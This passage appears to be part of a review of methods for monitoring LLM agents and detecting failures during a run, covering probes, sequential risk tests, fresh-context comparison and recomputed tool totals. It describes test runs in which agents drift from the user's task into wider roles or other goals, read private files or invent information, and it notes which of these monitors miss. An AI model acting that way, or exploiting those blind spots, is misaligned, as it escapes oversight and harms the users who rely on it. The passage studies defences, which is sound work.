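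A later version, which used the first 30 turns as its baseline, raised a coherence alarm in 5 to 8 of the 18 changing dialogues per model. To count as an early warning, this alarm had to come before the one for accuracy. In dialogues with both alarms, coherence came first in 3 of 5 with GPT-4o-mini, none of 2 with Llama and 1 of 7 with Gemma. A single dialogue contains too little data to detect a moderate drop, as the formula for the smallest detectable change predicts. That is part of the problem, but it doesn't explain why stability rose.

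These results may not carry over to current agents. The three models are old and weak by today's standards. Even the hardest questions were too easy for a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, so Şenol could not include it. The tasks all had exact answers, the models used no tools, and one person designed and ran the study. The study did not test token uncertainty. The correct summary shortened the prompt, removed the model's earlier answers and supplied the right state all at once, so the comparison doesn't show which of these changes mattered.

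### Does the response differ from ordinary drift?

A signal can respond as strongly to a harmless change as to a failure. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with a classifier that sorts data into two classes. In one simulation, the share of one class rose slowly from 10% to 45%, which did little harm to the classifier. In another, it rose from 50% to 85%, which substantially raised the error rate. They monitored both with conformal test martingales, detectors that accumulate evidence that the data's distribution has changed. The detectors behaved similarly in the two simulations, even though they used a score based on how well the classifier ranked the correct class.

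Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, found a similar problem with a probe on the activations of OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced the model's success rate from 57% to 17%. Within failed runs, the probe separated the last steps before a failure from earlier steps with an AUROC of 0.972. But at a threshold exceeded by about 5% of steps on unaltered images, it raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run on those images.

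Some of those warnings may have been correct, because the robot also failed in 43 of 100 runs with unaltered images. The AUROC may overstate how well the probe detects failure. If the program logged no specific error, it counted the time limit as the moment of failure, so a probe that only recognised late steps would have scored well. Training and test runs also used the same tasks and starting positions. When the researchers shifted the camera image instead of covering it, the AUROC was 0.689.

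### Runs that share a beginning

He and colleagues built a test in which benign and harmful runs start the same way. They used 80 benign runs by Claude Opus 4.6 on desktop tasks, financial reports and hospital records. For 81 further runs, they kept the beginning of a benign run and had the agent depart from the user's task at a marked point, for example by taking on a wider role or pursuing a related goal. Each harmful run has the same task as the benign run it is paired with, so a monitor can't tell them apart by recognising hard tasks.

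The monitor first has a language model list what the task requires. After each step, this model fills in a fixed form describing what the agent did. Ordinary code turns the form into three scores for how far the agent has departed from its permitted role, its goal and the available evidence, and accumulates them across steps. The monitor uses only the steps taken so far.

With GPT-4o or Qwen3.5-9B filling in the forms, the F1 score was above 93% in all three domains. (F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are true, with 100% being perfect.) At least 95.8% of benign runs in each domain raised no alarm. To check that the monitor responds to the task, He et al. kept the runs the same but gave the monitor the description of a different task. The monitor's scores rose as expected, separating matching from mismatched tasks with an AUROC of 0.962 to 0.999.

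This is good evidence that a comparison with the user's request can separate failure from ordinary variation, but the test favoured the monitor. The researchers designed the failures around role, goal and evidence, the same three ideas the monitor scores. An alarm at any step counted as a detection, so F1 doesn't measure the delay. The 95.8% figure corresponds to one false alarm in 24 runs, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 18%.

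Another 87 runs contained subtler failures, in which every step looked consistent with the task but the agent left part of it undone, relied on weak evidence or kept working after it had finished. The monitor's F1 on these runs ranged from 0% to 98.4%, with a median of 18.2% across the nine combinations of domain and model. The monitor did best on desktop tasks, where the screen usually shows when a task is complete. In financial and medical research, an agent rechecking a source looks much the same whether it is being careful or has lost track of the task.

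### Do enough steps remain?

Most failed runs in AFTraj-2K ended within three steps of the onset, which leaves little time to respond. Predicting failure in the first round would leave the most time. In experiments by Ruan and colleagues, probes on activations after the first round of the crafting game predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.86 for one model and 0.81 for another. In the web shop, the AUROC for one model rose from 0.59 after the first round to 0.90 by the third, while for another it was close to chance in the first two rounds.

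The researchers used the probes to stop runs that were likely to fail, checking after each of the first six rounds. A run that would succeed has to pass every check to finish. If two checks each let through 98% of such runs, between 96% and 98% pass both, depending on how many of the same runs the checks stop. The researchers therefore set the thresholds together, so that a chosen share of the runs that would succeed would pass all six checks.

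With that share set at 90%, stopping runs early saved 25% to 60% of the generated tokens across the six model-environment pairs. At 95%, it saved 14% to 45%. Scores based only on behaviour saved less: for one model in the web shop, they saved 10% of the tokens at the 95% setting, compared with 42% for the probe. In a harder environment with few successful runs to set the thresholds, the system stopped almost no runs by the weaker of two models, which is safer than stopping runs at random.

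A target of 90% means the system stops one in ten of the runs that would have succeeded. That may be acceptable when the only aim is to save computing time and the agent can try again, but it is twice the 5% false-alarm rate used in most of the examples so far.

First-round prediction also differs from detecting when a problem begins. The probes may partly be detecting task difficulty, which is enough to save computing time but doesn't show that anything has gone wrong in this run. Even a correct prediction doesn't identify a faulty step for the operator to repair.

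### Testing for harm instead of change

Signals from the run alone often can't distinguish harmless drift from failure, so other methods use outside information. The most direct kind is the true outcome of some of the agent's work.

Podkopaev and Ramdas test whether a model's *risk*, its average loss, has risen by more than the operator can tolerate. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. Write R₀ for the risk under healthy conditions, R for the present risk and ε for the tolerance. The method treats every change as harmless as long as

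R ≤ R₀ + ε

Neither risk is known exactly. The method calculates an upper limit U for the healthy risk from a set of labelled examples, and a lower limit L_t for the present risk from the first t new outcomes. It raises an alarm when

L_t > U + ε

The lower limit L_t is a *confidence sequence*, meaning it holds at all steps at once with a chosen probability. If U and the whole sequence L_t each have at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however often the monitor checks.

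In one experiment, a network trained on clean handwritten digits received distorted ones, and a test raised an alarm if it detected a rise of ten percentage points in the error rate. Blurring digits or drawing a zigzag across them clearly changes the input, but only shifted or otherwise displaced digits consistently raised an alarm, even though that distortion looks the least harmful to a person. In another experiment, which added fog to images, only the thickest of three levels consistently did enough harm to raise an alarm.

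The test can be slow to detect a change on a long run. Suppose a coding agent makes one edit per step, a hidden test can judge every edit, and the share of wrong edits rises from 10% to 30% after step 200. The operator tolerates a rise of five percentage points, so the limit is 15%. If the data can drift, the method tests the average risk since the start, and the 200 healthy steps hold that average down. The average doesn't pass 15% until 67 steps after the rise begins, and allowing for uncertainty delays detection further. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tests the average risk over all steps so far.

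Starting a new test at every step avoids this dilution. If each test has a chance δ of ever raising a false alarm, the average run length is at least 1/δ. The tolerance still slows detection, because separating 30% from 15% takes about twice as long as separating it from 10%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay depends inversely on the rise in risk, so more harmful changes are faster to detect.

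Agents rarely come with a label for every step. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) addresses this by training a second model on labelled examples to predict when the first one is wrong, then monitoring the share of cases with a high predicted error. The paper acknowledges that, without labels, nobody can confirm that the second model still works after the data have changed.

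*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) discusses methods that track disagreement between models and proposes an algorithm, D3M. It proves that, under certain assumptions about how the data change, D3M detects harmful changes and resists raising alarms about harmless ones. An operator would have to judge whether those assumptions hold for an agent. Disagreement between repeated answers from one model would have been a poor guide to failure in Şenol's dialogues, where GPT-4o-mini's answers still agreed 64% of the time when only 8% were right.

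### Allowing for known causes

A conditioned baseline allows for known causes of drift, such as task difficulty or prompt length. Şenol adjusted for difficulty when comparing the two halves of his dialogues. Accuracy with the full transcript was still 11.8 percentage points lower in the second half, so harder questions could not explain the difference. This figure understates the total loss because most of the decline came in the first twenty turns.

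The same adjustment can show that a signal adds nothing. In a separate study of short mathematics problems, Şenol tested whether consistency, coherence and stability predicted a wrong final answer after adjusting for model, turn, information revealed so far and prompt length. The remaining correlations were −0.05, 0.02 and −0.02. Consistency was measurable for only 29 of the 48 problems, so a small effect is still possible.

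The operator has to decide which causes are harmless. Every group of long dialogues in the study collapsed, so adjusting for turn number by comparing turn 80 only with turn 80 of earlier dialogues would have made 10% accuracy look normal and hidden the failure the monitor was supposed to find.

### Asking again in a fresh context

If a model is stuck on its own earlier mistakes, it may answer the same question differently when the prompt leaves them out. The study with short problems measured this effect on 48 problems, each split into four to nine pieces that arrived one per turn. One version of the prompt contained the user's messages and the model's own replies, and the other contained only the user's messages.

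At the final turn, GPT-4o-mini solved 69% of the problems when the prompt included its earlier replies and 90% when it didn't. Mistral-7B solved 6% with its replies and 35% without them. Llama-4 Scout solved 85% with its replies and 96% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

The paired results show roughly how a monitor that compares the two final answers would have performed, though Şenol did not test one. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever the answers differ would catch every case in which only the fresh answer is right, but it would also raise a false alarm when only the original answer is right.

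| Model | Wrong original answers | Of these, certain to raise an alarm | Right original answers | Of these, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 15 | 12 | 33 | 2 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 7 | 6 | 41 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 45 | 16 | 3 | 2 |

When both answers are wrong, the monitor raises an alarm only if they differ, so the number of failures caught could be higher. The method looks promising for the two stronger models and poor for Mistral, whose fresh answers were usually wrong too. The numbers are small and come from short problems, with the comparison made at the final turn.

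An earlier comparison worked less well. At each turn before the last, Şenol recorded a lag if the model was ready to answer with the fresh prompt but still asked for more information with the full one. The accumulated lag predicted whether the model would also lag at the last turn with an AUROC of 0.63. The lag at the latest turn alone did slightly better, at 0.67, which suggests that the measure mostly detected that the model had already fallen behind.

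For an agent, the fresh prompt would need to include the user's request and the tool results but omit the agent's own conclusions. Someone has to keep that record separately, and each comparison requires another model call. If a tool returned a wrong number, both answers would rely on it, so they could agree and still be wrong.

### Recomputing results from tool outputs

A program can check some results without using a model. For tasks in which an agent looks up amounts and reports their total, Dubey wrote a program that adds up the amounts the tools returned and compares the sum with the agent's answer. Another check tests whether the agent made every call the task requires. Neither check has a threshold or a baseline, so drift in the agent's behaviour can't cause a false alarm.

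| Method, on the same runs | Failures caught | Healthy runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputed totals | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recomputed totals and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| Statistical monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |

The agents in this comparison ran at a temperature of 0.2. At 0.9, the checks that recomputed totals caught 65% of failures and the monitor caught 40%. The checks again flagged no healthy runs.

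Dubey then tested the frozen checks on 120 new runs. The totals alone caught 54% of failures, and both checks together caught 93%. The two checks caught all 36 arithmetic errors but only 4 of 8 cases of invented information. When Dubey provoked agents into inventing information, the checks caught all 26 cases.

Recomputation works well here because the task has one right answer that follows from the tool results. A program can't determine this way whether a report emphasises the right points or whether a software design suits its purpose. Someone also has to list in advance the calls a task requires, which is difficult for open-ended research.

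The checks also miss failures that leave the calculation intact:

- If a tool returns a plausible but wrong amount, the agent's total agrees with the recomputed one, and both are wrong.
- If a tool result never reaches the log, the program has nothing to compare with the answer.
- If the agent reads private files it didn't need, or continues after finishing, its total can still be correct.

The program also can't check a total until the agent states one, usually at the end of the run. It can then keep a wrong answer from reaching the user, but it can't undo an email the agent sent 100 steps earlier.
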